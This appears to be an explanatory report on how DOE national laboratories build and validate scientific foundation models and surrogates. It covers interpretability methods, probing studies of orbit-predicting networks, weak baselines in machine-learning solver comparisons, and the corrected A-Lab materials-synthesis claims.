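# Trust in AI models for scientific discovery: interpretability and validation of multimodal data analysis in national laboratories

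## What are scientific foundation models, and what do national laboratories use them for?

A foundation model is a large neural network that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. The best-known examples work on text. A scientific foundation model learns mainly from scientific data, such as simulations, detector signals, spectra and microscope images. The national laboratories of the US Department of Energy (DOE) are building such models, and adopting commercial ones, because their instruments now produce data faster than people or older software can analyse it. Scientists publish results based on the models' output and use scarce instrument time to follow up on it, so they need reasons to trust it.

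### Laboratories, user facilities and their data

*Foundation Models for Scientific Discovery and Innovation* (National Academies, 2025) describes the DOE's 17 national laboratories as federally funded research centres that work on long-term problems for the government. The laboratories are not allowed to manufacture products or compete with industry, and they have no shareholders.

Many national laboratories run user facilities, which are large instruments that outside researchers apply to use, often for only a few days. At a light source, for example, an electron accelerator produces very bright X-rays for dozens of experimental stations called beamlines. A visiting team brings its samples, measures them and goes home to analyse the data. Because the analysis came last, teams often discovered that a sample had been misaligned only after their session had ended, according to Lab Manager's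 *Researchers collaborating on imaging data analysis using AI*.

The data come in several kinds, or modalities. Detectors record diffraction patterns, which a beam leaves after scattering off a sample. Other instruments produce images, spectra and time series, supercomputers add simulated fields, and logbooks and papers contain text. One X-ray scan of a square millimetre generates 200 terabytes at 16 gigabits per second, according to Argonne National Laboratory's *AI enables realtime coherent imaging*. Recording it at that rate takes about 28 hours. To handle such volumes, Argonne trained neural networks on supercomputers as the data arrived and loaded the updated networks onto a palm-sized device at the beamline. In demonstrations at Argonne's light source, the Advanced Photon Source, the system handled 2,000 frames a second.

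### How developers build a foundation model

Training starts with a stage called pretraining, which needs no human labels. Software hides part of each record, such as a patch of an image or the next point on a particle's track, and the network predicts the missing part. The software measures the error, adjusts the network's internal weights slightly to reduce it, and repeats the process with other records many millions of times. Researchers call this self-supervised learning because the data supply the answers. *FM4NPP* (Ren and Li, 2025) presents a foundation model for nuclear and particle physics from Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, and points to language models, which are also pretrained without labels and then used for many tasks. Needing fewer labels matters in science, where each one may take an expert's time to produce.

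To predict well, the network has to encode regularities in its data. The pretrained network *f* turns an input *x* into a list of numbers, *z = f(x)*, which is the model's representation of that input. Inputs that are alike in ways useful for prediction tend to get similar lists. Much of the difficulty in interpreting these models arises because nobody assigns a meaning to the individual numbers.

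A small module called a head, *g*, then turns the representation into one specific prediction, *y = g(z)*. Developers can often train the head on a modest set of labelled examples. One head might identify the particle that left a track while another estimates its energy, both from the same *z*. Developers can keep *f* fixed while they train the head, or adjust *f* as well, which is called fine-tuning. The university William & Mary (2026) says particle physics researchers could use one pretrained model for new applications, and even other experiments, and so test ideas sooner. However, a flaw in the shared representation can affect every head that depends on it.

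Multimodal models also combine different kinds of data. In *Multimodal Foundation Models for Materials*, a project at Argonne's supercomputing centre (ALCF), a separate network encodes each kind of data about a material as a list of numbers, and the system fuses these lists into one. The hope is that one shared representation will capture very different descriptions of the same material.

### Three kinds of model in use

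Much of the national laboratories' demand is for surrogates, which are narrower than the scientific foundation models that attract the most attention. A surrogate is a learned model that stands in for a slow simulation. Researchers run the simulation thousands of times with different settings, train a neural network to predict the results from the settings, and then query the network, which answers far faster. The Department of Energy's *What is ModCon?* (2026), a set of slides from an April meeting, lists developing surrogates first among the research needs that project teams ranked. Seven teams named it, though only a small share of the teams had replied by then. A surrogate inherits its simulation's faults, so it also misses any effect the simulation leaves out.

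General-purpose models are commercial or open models, usually built around language, that companies make for any user and any task. The laboratories use them as assistants, which answer questions or write code, and as agents, which plan a series of steps and call other software to carry them out. The slides from the Department of Energy give an example from a particle accelerator team. A language model receives a question and relevant documents, draws up a plan and calls a simulation tool. The tool returns its results, and the cycle repeats under human oversight.

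One workflow can contain all of these. The teams' demonstrations included language models that call specialised agents, surrogates that speed up optimisation, and language models that check whether an output is valid. A scientist who looks only at the final answer may therefore not know whether an error came from the plan, the surrogate or the validity check.

The boundaries are not sharp either. Argonne funded the work in *Adapting General-Purpose Foundation Models for X-ray Ptychography in Low-Data Regimes*, which adapts general-purpose models to an imaging technique with few training examples. A model adapted this way performs a specialized task, although most of its training had nothing to do with X-rays.

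### The Genesis Mission and its institutions

Most of this activity now falls under one federal programme. On 24 November 2025, President Trump signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission, a DOE-led effort to speed up research with AI. *Trump Administration Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Boost Science through AI* (McKenzie, 2025) reported that the order called for a platform to train scientific foundation models and create agents that test hypotheses and automate research. The order itself committed no funding. Its stated aim was to double the productivity of American science within a decade, and *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) reported that this was still the aim a year later.

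In October 2026, the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026) put the first-year total at 297 funded projects. The last batch included 12 larger awards totaling $159 million.

Two bodies supply shared services. The American Science Cloud is a secure computing environment that connects the laboratories' supercomputers, instruments and datasets. Each laboratory contributes its own tools and data, and there is no central bank of servers. The Transformational AI Models Consortium, or ModCon, develops methods and software for the teams that build models, including tools for evaluation and safety. All 17 laboratories take part in ModCon, and its director is at Argonne. The Department of Energy's *Building Transformational AI & Data for Science* (2026) lists 16 early model teams, whose subjects include the power grid, nuclear reactors, fusion and cosmology.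 Two of them, MAIQMag and SYNAPS-I, show what multimodal analysis involves.

### MAIQMag: quantum magnets

Yongqiang Cheng of Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee leads MAIQMag (Multimodal AI for 2D Quantum Magnets), which aims to speed up the discovery and design of useful quantum magnetic materials, according to Argonne National Laboratory's *ModCon* page. Cheng is also a corresponding author on a detailed study of this type, by Liu, Ranganathan and colleagues (2026). *Observation geometry for uncertainty-aware Hamiltonian inference and experimental design in quantum magnets* examines NiPS₃, a layered magnet.

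Physicists describe such a magnet by its spin Hamiltonian, a formula for the energy of its atoms' magnetic moments. The version that Liu and colleagues use for NiPS₃ has nine parameters. Seven set how strongly neighbouring moments act on one another, and two set the directions in which the moments tend to point. No instrument measures these parameters directly, so researchers scatter neutrons off the material and record how much momentum and energy the neutrons exchange with it. They then search for values that would produce the spectrum they saw, but quite different sets of values can produce almost the same spectrum.

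The measurements come in two modalities, single-crystal and powder. A single crystal preserves information about direction, but large crystals are hard to grow and each orientation covers only part of the range. Powder is easier to prepare and gives a quick overview, but the measurement averages over all directions.

Simulating a spectrum for every plausible set of parameter values is infeasible. With 18,000 simulations, a regular grid over nine parameters would have only about three values for each. Liu and colleagues instead used their 18,000 simulations to train a surrogate. One network encodes the nine parameters, and two others convert that encoding into predicted spectra, one for crystals and one for powder. The surrogate was fast enough for Bayesian inference, which returns a distribution over all the parameter sets compatible with the data rather than a single best fit.

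They then drew 2,048 parameter sets from that distribution, ran each through conventional simulation software and compared the results with real spectra from both kinds of sample. This is a good check because it didn't involve the surrogate. Some of the sets matched both kinds of data at least as well as the previously published values did. Several parameters, including the two that set the preferred directions, remained poorly determined. The team could anticipate this by using the surrogate to see how much a spectrum changes when one parameter changes. In simulated experiments, the parameters with little effect generally stayed uncertain.

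Liu and colleagues also used the surrogate to choose the next crystal orientation to measure, picking the one where predictions for the remaining candidates differed most. In simulated experiments, starting from powder data narrowed the range for some parameters but did not consistently bring the estimates closer to the true values.

This surrogate is not a foundation model, since it covers only one form of Hamiltonian for one material. Liu and colleagues linked its two kinds of data through nine named physical quantities instead of a learned representation, because instrument effects and sample imperfections that simulations omit can make a learned representation less robust and harder to interpret.

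### SYNAPS-I: X-ray and neutron images

SYNAPS-I (Synergistic Neutron and Photon Science – Intelligence) is closer to the idea of a foundation model. Its team, led by Alexander Hexemer of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, draws on petabytes of images from seven X-ray and neutron user facilities (Berkeley Lab, *How a Machine Learning Pipeline Could Accelerate Innovation*, 2026). The team concentrates on two tasks.

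One example is ptychography, a form of X-ray microscopy that needs no lens. The beam moves across the sample in overlapping steps, a detector records a diffraction pattern at each step, and a computer reconstructs an image from the patterns. A neural network can do this orders of magnitude faster than the conventional calculation, but earlier networks performed poorly when experimental conditions changed, according to *Towards generalizable deep ptychography neural networks* (Vong, Henke and colleagues, 2025). Vong and colleagues trained a network on synthetic data with many different shapes of X-ray beam and built the physics of the measurement into it. That single network could then reconstruct images from unfamiliar experiments at several beamlines.

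The other task is segmentation, deciding which parts of an image belong to which object. A battery material may hold millions of grains, and outlining them by hand takes a very long time. Hexemer told Berkeley Lab that existing segmentation models for everyday photographs do not work well on scientific images, which SYNAPS-I is meant to handle. Lab Manager describes the system as a foundation model with a billion parameters and the physics of imaging built in. ASNT's *Radiographic Testing* says it combines neutron, X-ray and microscopy data in a single model.

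The speed lets researchers see a result while the sample is still in the beam and decide what to measure next. It also means a convincing but wrong image could misdirect the rest of the session before anyone has time for a slower check.

### Interpretability, validation and uncertainty

Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand how a model produces its outputs. Amirian, Dale and colleagues (2025), in *Building Trustworthy AI for Materials Discovery*, class decision trees as interpretable and note that most large neural networks trade interpretability for performance. For those networks, researchers turn to explanations, which are specific accounts of why a model gave an output or what it encodes. An explanation often comes from a second model built to describe the first, and it may be wrong. Usage varies widely in this field, as Amirian and colleagues acknowledge, and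 some writers treat "interpretability" and "explanation" as synonyms.

Verification means checking whether developers have implemented a model correctly and whether its outputs obey required constraints, such as the conservation of energy. For the magnet surrogate, one could verify that its powder spectrum equals the average of its crystal spectra over all directions, as physics requires. Validation compares a model's outputs with the real system for a stated use. The comparison of NiPS₃ simulations with measured neutron spectra was validation, though more of the inferred parameters than of the surrogate itself. A model can pass verification but fail validation if, for example, it perfectly reproduces an incorrect simulation.

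Uncertainty is how far a prediction may be from the truth. Quantifying it means attaching a range or a probability to the prediction and giving some idea of where the doubt comes from. Amirian and colleagues point out that different methods give different estimates, so a stated uncertainty needs checking too.

### Reliance on tools and trust in people

Trusting an AI model is different from relying on it, although people in the field commonly speak of "trustworthy AI". Bruynseels, Asveld and van den Hoven (2025), three philosophers at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands, examine this difference for science in *Foundation models for research*. They ask whether a scientific foundation model is a tool or a research partner.

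To rely on something is to act on the assumption that it will perform. A chemist relies on a thermometer, and if it fails she may be disappointed but cannot reasonably feel betrayed. Trust requires something more, and philosophers disagree about what. Annette Baier thought it was goodwill, meaning that the person I trust cares about what I value. Katherine Hawley thought a commitment was enough. A passenger can trust a pilot who feels nothing for her, because the pilot committed to flying safely by accepting the job. Scientists similarly commit to reaching their claims by procedures that their field accepts, and colleagues can hold them to that commitment.

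Bruynseels and colleagues think a foundation model is only partly comparable to a thermometer. A thermometer relies on well-understood physics. A protein database is more complicated, but a user can trace each answer to particular records and from there to the original experiments. Users usually cannot do this with a foundation model trained on the same records. The model is also open-ended, so good performance on one question does not guarantee good performance on the next.

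The case for calling AI a partner is strongest for agents, which act on their own, adapt and can lay out their reasoning step by step. Some philosophical definitions of agency require no more than that. Bruynseels and colleagues reply that an AI agent has no goodwill or intentions and cannot be responsible for what it does, so trusting the agent itself is a category mistake. The appropriate attitude is a "thick" form of reliance, in which scientists expect predictable results and expect the designers to have built in the field's values and accepted procedures.

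Their argument relies on the claim that these systems lack mental states, which they adopt from other philosophers with little defence. The practical conclusion can hold without that claim, because when a wrong result enters the literature, people and institutions must retract it, answer for it and change how they work. "Thick" reliance is a less satisfactory guide, since a scientist can check whether a model follows a procedure but would struggle to check whether it embodies a value. In an article that McKenzie quotes, Darío Gil, who leads the Genesis Mission, and the physicist Kathryn Moler argued that AI can become "a true partner in science" only if researchers get results from it that others can check, and make their data, methods and code public. Those duties fall on the scientists, so in practice Gil's position is close to the Delft view.

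A working scientist's goal is calibrated reliance, which means using a model's output when it is right and setting it aside when it is wrong. Trust applies instead to the people and organisations behind the model. Bruynseels and colleagues note that users often face two layers of obscurity, because they cannot follow the model's computation and the developer does not disclose how it trained the model. Google DeepMind, for example, released its protein-structure model AlphaFold 3 without the code, and published the code six months later. A national laboratory that trains a model on its own data can remove much of the second layer. It can do less about a commercial model, because the company decides what to disclose.

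## Why is accurate prediction not enough for a scientist to rely on a model?

To calibrate her reliance on a model, a scientist must know when it is likely to be right. She usually has only an accuracy figure, which developers measure on data they held back from training. A low figure is a good reason to reject the model, but a high one can still mislead her.

### Good candidates are rare

Suppose a laboratory has 10,000 candidate materials, of which 100 would work. A model finds 90% of the good ones and wrongly passes 5% of the rest, so it selects 90 good candidates and 495 bad ones. If the laboratory tests all 585, about 85% of the experiments will fail.

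The model is nevertheless right about 9,495 of the 10,000 candidates, an accuracy of 95%. A useless program that rejected everything would score 99%.

In general, let *p* be the share of candidates that are good, *s* the share of good ones that the model finds, and *f* the share of bad ones that it wrongly passes. The share of selected candidates that are good is then

*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

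When *p* is small, the share depends mostly on *f*. If the model found all 100 good candidates instead of 90, the share would rise only from 15% to 17%. If it still found 90 but wrongly passed 1% of the bad ones instead of 5%, the share would rise to 48%.

Even a properly run test can give a false impression of how useful a model's selections will be. Developers often test on a set with about as many good examples as bad ones, and by the same formula, 95% of this model's selections from such a set would be good. The laboratory gets 15% from the same model because *p*, the share of candidates that are good, is lower in its search. Nobody knows *p* before a real search. A team can estimate it by testing some candidates at random, including ones the model rejected, but if one in a hundred is good, even a rough estimate will take several hundred tests.

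A yield of 15% may still be excellent. Picking at random would yield 1%, so the model makes each experiment fifteen times as likely to succeed. That improvement is much more useful when a robot can run the follow-up overnight than when each test takes a day at a light source. It is a mistake, though, to count a selected candidate as a discovery before anyone has done the experiment. According to *From prediction to realization*, an article on AI agents in materials research, AI had identified millions of stable inorganic structures, but researchers had made only several hundred of them. Nobody has tried to make most of the others, so these figures don't measure how often the predictions fail.

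A second check helps a great deal if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. With the same error rates, it would pass 81 of the 90 good candidates and about 25 of the 495 bad ones, so 77% of the remaining candidates would be good. But if both checks depend on the same wrong assumption, the same bad candidates can pass both.

### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

The error rates in this example were fixed, but in practice they may change when new candidates differ from the test data, as they usually do in discovery. A model that has learned the governing law might stay accurate on these candidates, while one that has learned only regularities in its training data might not. Scientists can't distinguish the two from test accuracy alone.

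The best-known demonstration comes from *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025), which examines whether a neural network that predicts orbits has also learned laws like Newton's. Kepler could predict the planets' positions very precisely from the shapes of their orbits. Newton later explained those shapes with laws that also applied to much else.

To find out, Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one to ten planets, and recorded the positions of the planets and the sun at regular intervals. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next position from the earlier ones. On solar systems outside its training data, the transformer's average squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from simply repeating the last position.

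They then applied a test they call an inductive bias probe, although "probe" more often means a simple model that reads a known quantity from a network's representation. A learning method given only a few examples must generalize from them, and its inductive bias is its tendency to do so in one way rather than another. In Newton's mechanics, what a planet does next depends only on its state, meaning the masses and the relative positions and velocities. A network that had learned this should treat two orbits alike when their states are alike.

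Vafa and colleagues made 100 small datasets, each with 100 examples, in which the quantity to predict was a simple function of the state. They fine-tuned a separate copy of the transformer on each dataset and collected its predictions for other orbits. For comparison, they did the same with an "oracle", a small model given the true state as input. The oracle's predictions showed which orbits a Newtonian learner would treat as similar. The transformer, by contrast, often gave similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

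In a more concrete test, the team fine-tuned the network to predict the force between a planet and its sun, first for our own solar system and then for thousands of simulated ones. Under Newton's law, this force is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses and *r* is the distance. The team then ran symbolic regression, a computer search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, on the network's predictions. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, none of them Newton's. Three of the five did not involve distance at all, including one that made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)). When the team applied the same procedure to the oracle, the search found the correct law all five times, so the data and the search method were good enough.

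An experiment with the board game Othello suggests why a model can predict accurately without representing everything about the system it was trained on. Networks that had learned to predict legal moves almost perfectly often got the board wrong when researchers fine-tuned them to reconstruct it. Yet the wrong board often allowed the same next moves as the right one. Training on next moves rewards a network only for capturing what affects the next move, so the network can leave out the rest without predicting any worse.

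These results show that near-perfect accuracy on one quantity is weak evidence of accuracy on another, even when physics closely links the two. The orbit forecasts were still accurate on new systems. Symbolic regression returns the best formula it can build from the functions it is allowed to use, so a strange formula with nested cosines shows only that the network's output did not follow Newton's law, not that the network contains that formula. The method also requires researchers to name the law they are looking for, which they cannot do when the law is unknown.

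### Replies to the orbit experiment

A more serious objection is that fine-tuning changes the network under test. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue that fine-tuning destroyed physics the network had already encoded. They repeated the orbit experiment and also tested the pretrained network unchanged, training only a linear probe (a weighted sum of the network's internal numbers) to estimate the force. On 50 test sets with conditions outside the training range, the probe's estimates had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.05 after full fine-tuning. A formula fitted to the probe's estimates included the correct 1/*r*² term plus some residual error.

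Internò and colleagues attribute this to narrow fine-tuning data. Every star in the set had the same mass, and fine-tuning weakened the network's encoding of speed and distance while leaving that of mass intact. They also found the opposite error in a simulation of a supernova, where the pretrained networks had predicted poorly. The linear probe recovered almost no information about the target quantity, but full fine-tuning reached a correlation of 0.71, presumably because the network learned the quantity during fine-tuning. Performance after fine-tuning can therefore understate or overstate what a network had learned in pretraining.

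This undermines the claim that pretraining taught the network nothing like Newton's law, but it is less reassuring for someone who wants to use such a model. The probe's readings were off by about 25% on average, a large error for a law of gravity. Laboratories also routinely fine-tune foundation models, often on small and narrow datasets. If fine-tuning can erase physics the model had learned, then tests of the original model are weak evidence about the adapted one.

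Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, instead looked for the cause in how the network received its data. The original team had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and let the network learn a separate code for each bin, so at the start of training the codes for neighbouring positions were no more alike than those for distant ones. Even after training, the codes formed only a rough map of space, and the network could hardly learn gravity without accurate distances. Liu and colleagues supplied the coordinates as continuous numbers and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up.

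They then varied how many past positions the network could use. With 100 positions, its representation encoded the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly but the force only moderately well, so it resembled Kepler's description. With two, the result was reversed, and a linear probe could read the force almost exactly. Under Newton's laws, the two most recent positions are enough to calculate the next one if the time steps are short.

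The Keplerian network made more accurate long-range forecasts than the Newtonian one, so a developer choosing between them by accuracy would have picked the network that fits curves. Liu and colleagues speculate that the Newtonian network would do better in situations unlike its training data. They also simplified the problem by using orbits around a single sun, so the network did not have to learn how force depends on the sun's mass.

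Tests of larger models suggest that the difficulty extends beyond planets. *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark with a co-author at Los Alamos National Laboratory, compared five physics foundation models on eight equations for phenomena such as waves, turbulent flow and chemical patterns. It varied the complexity of the starting conditions and the time between successive frames. When the time between frames fell outside the training range, errors averaged 4.8 times those under familiar conditions. The median was 1.9 times, so some very large errors pulled up the average. For waves, the errors were about nine times as large, although the equation had not changed.

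Pretraining did not reliably help. In 37.5% of model-equation pairs, the pretrained version did worse than a version of the same size trained from scratch. Larger models were often more accurate, but they improved more under familiar conditions than under unfamiliar ones, which widened the gap between the two. Chu and colleagues recommend that users check a model's performance in the conditions they care about, because a single average hides these differences. An error range that developers set under familiar conditions can also fail under unfamiliar ones, because the model's accuracy differs between them.

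Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026) draw a stronger conclusion in *From Observation to Insight*. They argue that predicting something is different from explaining it. Given the angle of the sun, one can calculate a flagpole's height from its shadow as easily as the shadow from the height, but the shadow doesn't explain why the flagpole is that tall. They think developers must design models around reusable mechanisms from the start, because researchers can't count on extracting mechanisms afterwards. Their starkest example is the orbit experiment, which is less decisive now that a linear probe has recovered much of the force. They also cite models of gene activity, whose internal workings reflect which genes are active together rather than which genes control others. These models do not yet beat simpler methods at predicting what happens when researchers disturb a cell's genes.

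If a scientist wants to estimate values between conditions that her team has already measured, a model's accuracy under those conditions is good evidence that she can rely on its estimates, even if it hasn't learned the underlying law. That accuracy is much weaker evidence that the model will work for a new class of material or at a temperature nobody has tried. To rely on it there, she needs either measurements from the new conditions or a good reason to think the same regularities hold.

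### Weak competitors in published comparisons

Published figures also depend on what researchers compare a model with. This matters especially for surrogates, whose main appeal is speed. Many surrogates solve partial differential equations, which describe how quantities such as pressure and velocity vary in space and time. Researchers test whether a neural network can solve these equations faster than conventional numerical programs.

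McGreivy and Hakim (2024), researchers at Princeton University and the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, a DOE laboratory, examined whether machine learning had been compared fairly with conventional solvers. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, they found 82 papers that used machine learning to solve equations related to fluids and compared its speed with that of a conventional solver. Of these, 76 claimed that machine learning was faster, but 60 of those 76 had used a weak baseline, meaning an unfairly slow conventional solver.

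One common fault was comparing a fast, approximate network with a slow, precise solver. A conventional solver also runs faster if its user accepts a less accurate answer, so a fair comparison requires equal accuracy or equal running time. Otherwise, as McGreivy and Hakim point out, a method run at low accuracy could appear to be orders of magnitude faster than the same method run at high accuracy. The other fault was choosing an inefficient solver when much better ones existed. Even specialists in numerical methods find it difficult to choose a good solver, and many machine learning researchers lack that expertise.

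McGreivy and Hakim repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger solvers, and the conventional method won seven. In one case machine learning kept its lead, but its advantage fell from a thousandfold to sevenfold when the original solver, which used a grid of 64 by 64 cells, was replaced with a more efficient method on a grid of 7 by 7 cells. In another comparison, a network that was supposedly a thousand times faster was actually ten times slower.

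They also looked for unreported failures. Physics-informed neural networks, which use the equation itself in training, are generally known in the field to be slower than conventional solvers at this task. In a random sample of 60 papers on such networks, only seven included any speed comparison. Of the 76 papers that claimed to outperform conventional solvers, 61 mentioned it in the abstract. A reader who relied on abstracts would learn of the successes and very few of the failures.

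Even a fair speed comparison between a surrogate and a conventional simulation usually excludes the time spent generating the training data and training the network. The quantum magnet surrogate at Oak Ridge needed 18,000 conventional simulations before it could be used. That is worthwhile for a statistical search that needs vast numbers of spectra, but not for a researcher who needs fifty.

The review is now partly out of date. Its search ended in April 2023, before most of today's physics foundation models appeared, and it covered only equations from its two authors' own field, so its 79% is not an estimate for current papers or other sciences. Evaluation has since become broader. For example, the benchmark by Chu and colleagues includes 25 test conditions for every equation. But it compares neural networks with one another and does not time them against conventional solvers, so it doesn't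 show whether they are faster. Reporting in materials science also remains uneven. Amirian and colleagues scored 63 papers on whether they addressed each of seven aspects of trustworthiness, such as robustness to noise, and the median score was five. Papers earned a point for addressing an aspect at all, so the scores are weak evidence of how well they did so.

### A-Lab and its new materials

A case from Berkeley Lab shows how several of these problems can occur together in a single result. At the lab's A-Lab, robots mix powders, heat them in furnaces and examine the products, while software decides what to try next. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) reported that A-Lab had made 41 new compounds in 17 days, out of 58 it attempted.

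The targets came from the Materials Project, a database of computed crystal structures, and the team cross-checked them against a similar database from Google DeepMind. Calculations indicated that each target should be stable or very nearly stable. Language models trained on published recipes suggested ingredients for the first recipe, and another model suggested the temperature. If less than half of the product was the intended compound, another program proposed a different recipe.

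A-Lab used X-ray diffraction to identify what it had made. The regularly spaced atoms in a crystal scatter X-rays to produce a pattern of peaks at angles characteristic of its structure. Neural networks compared each measured pattern with reference patterns and estimated how much of each compound the powder contained. A program then performed Rietveld refinement, which adjusts a proposed crystal structure until its calculated pattern fits the measured one.

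A-Lab had no measured X-ray patterns for its target compounds, because there were supposed to be no earlier experimental reports of them. The software therefore calculated the patterns from structures in the Materials Project, a database that describes every compound as ordered, with a particular element at each position in the crystal. In real materials, two similar elements often share positions at random. Such a disordered compound can have nearly the same X-ray pattern as the ordered version, because the order may show up only in a few weak extra peaks.

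Chemists at Princeton and University College London soon re-examined A-Lab's results and objected. *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024) argues that two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known, disordered versions of the predicted compounds. If so, A-Lab had made real materials but misidentified known compounds as new.

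Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2026) replied formally in *Nature* with *Author Correction*, where they acknowledged that readers could misinterpret the original claim of novelty. They had meant that the materials were new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They also went through the diffraction patterns by hand, and *Nature* had reviewers assess this new analysis. It confirmed 36 of 40 successes and found the other four inconclusive. The team removed one more compound, Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈, because it had been in the training data by mistake.

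The corrected paper, now titled *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, reports 36 successes out of 57, counting a partly disordered version of a target as a success. That standard is reasonable for testing whether robots can make a compound without a recipe, but it does not answer the objection that the compound was already known. The copy in the PubMed Central archive still has an uncorrected one-line summary that reports 41 novel compounds.

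The work is still a respectable engineering result. Szymanski and colleagues found that each of the 36 patterns could be explained only if the target was present, although many samples also contained prominent by-products. They attributed three of the failures to errors in the computed energies. Targets with better computed stability were not clearly easier to make, but the team had chosen only targets that looked stable or nearly so, which left little variation to test.

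The software was right about 36 of the 40 patterns, or 90%. The headline claim still failed, because identifying a compound does not establish that nobody has made it before. Different checks would have caught the pattern errors and the mistaken claim of novelty.

| Error | Check that would have caught it |
|---|---|
| Describing the compounds as new | A search of measured structures and the literature, including disordered versions of each target |
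| Mistaking a disordered compound for an ordered one | Refinement of both structures against the same pattern, and neutron diffraction where X-rays cannot decide |
| Counting four ambiguous patterns as successes | Refinement with known compounds in place of the target, and a specialist's review of close results |
| Attempting a compound from the training data | An automatic comparison of the target list with the training data before the run |

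Neutrons help detect disorder because they can often distinguish elements that scatter X-rays almost equally. More importantly, a neutron measurement does not depend on the database's assumption that the structures are ordered. A-Lab took both its targets and their expected diffraction patterns from the same computed structures, so its identification step was a poor test of whether those structures were right. A more accurate neural network trained on the same patterns would have had the same weakness.

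## How can researchers see what a scientific model has learned?

Scientists who want a reason to rely on a model in unfamiliar conditions can examine the numbers it computes internally. In a weather model, for example, some of these numbers may track a storm's position and pressure. If researchers change those numbers and the forecast changes as physics requires, they have evidence for relying on the model that a test score cannot provide.

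Most methods for seeing what a model has learned come from research on language and image models, but a proposed interpretation is often easier to check in science. If researchers think that part of a weather model represents cyclones, they can check this against records of where cyclones were and equations that link a cyclone's winds to its pressure, whereas no instrument can measure sarcasm to test whether part of a language model represents it. With a simulator, researchers can also produce two cases that differ in a single quantity, which is very hard to do with text.

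Naming the concepts a model has learned is harder when it was trained on scientific data than when it was trained on text. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (MacMillan and Ouellette, 2025) points out that people already have words for the concepts in a text, while physicists still disagree about what counts as a coherent structure in a flow.

### Attribution

An attribution method takes a trained model and one input, and scores each part of the input by its influence on a chosen output. The simplest score is the gradient, ∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ, which is how fast the output *f* changes as *x*ᵢ, one part of the input, changes. If the input is an image or a weather map, researchers usually draw the scores as a map, called a saliency map.

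Suppose a model computes *f* = 3*x*₁ + 0.5*x*₂ and receives *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = 10, so its output is 8. The gradients are 3 and 0.5, which makes *x*₁ look more important. Another common method multiplies each gradient by its input, which gives 3 and 5 and makes *x*₂ look more important. Both results are correct because the gradients measure how much a small change in each input would affect the output, while the products divide the output of 8 between the two inputs.

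The products implicitly compare the input with a baseline in which everything is zero, which is a strange choice for many physical quantities. Integrated Gradients lets the user choose a different baseline. It multiplies each input's difference from its baseline value by the average gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the actual input. SHAP, another popular method, replaces inputs with their baseline values in many combinations and averages each input's effect on the output. With a baseline of *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = 8, both methods give scores of 0 and 1, because only *x*₂ has changed and the output has risen by 1.

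Researchers can use different baselines to answer different questions. In *Carefully choose the baseline* (2022), Mamalakis and colleagues studied a network that estimates the average global temperature from a map of yearly temperatures. When they used the average for 1850–1880 as the baseline, the scores showed which regions had made 2022 warmer than that period, mainly land and mid-latitude oceans. With a baseline of zero, the tropics and subtropics stood out instead.

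For most models, nobody knows what the correct scores are. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, got around this by using the Lorenz system, a very simplified model of convection:

*dx*/*dt* = 10(*y* − *x*)
*dy*/*dt* = *x*(28 − *z*) − *y*
*dz*/*dt* = *xy* − (8/3)*z*

Researchers trained a small network to predict the state of a system with known equations a short time ahead, which it did almost perfectly (*R*² = 0.9999). They calculated from the equations alone how each output should respond to each input, and built a separate reference for each family of interpretability methods. The gradients were almost uncorrelated with the scores that multiply gradients by inputs, so two sound methods can give almost unrelated results for the same network.

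The Lorenz system circles one of two lobes and sometimes crosses to the other. Near the crossing, a tiny difference determines where it goes next. The network's forecasts were somewhat less accurate near the crossing, but its scores agreed best with the equations there. Agreement was worst inside the lobes, where the forecasts were better. Higgs and colleagues explain that errors grow slowly inside a lobe, so a network can respond incorrectly to its inputs and still forecast well.

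Comparisons on real weather models have had mixed results. For the storm Xynthia, the gradients of an AI model and a conventional model highlighted the same narrow band of moisture. Another team found that the gradients of GraphCast, a weather model from Google DeepMind, overstated the effect of moisture by an order of magnitude and lacked the expected pattern upwind.

An attribution map can also look sensible without depending on anything the model has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues tested for this by replacing a network's trained weights with random ones, and some methods still produced nearly the same map. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) argues that a method can fail this test for other reasons, partly because the original comparison ignored whether scores were positive or negative. Even a map that passes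 shows only which inputs the output is sensitive to, not what the model calculated from them.

### Probes

A probe estimates a known quantity *s* from a model's representation *h*. The probe of the orbit network, for example, recovered much of the force. Researchers fit a simple formula, usually *ŝ* = *Wh* + *b*, to many examples without changing the model. If the formula estimates *s* accurately on new examples, the representation contains *s* in a form that is easy to extract.

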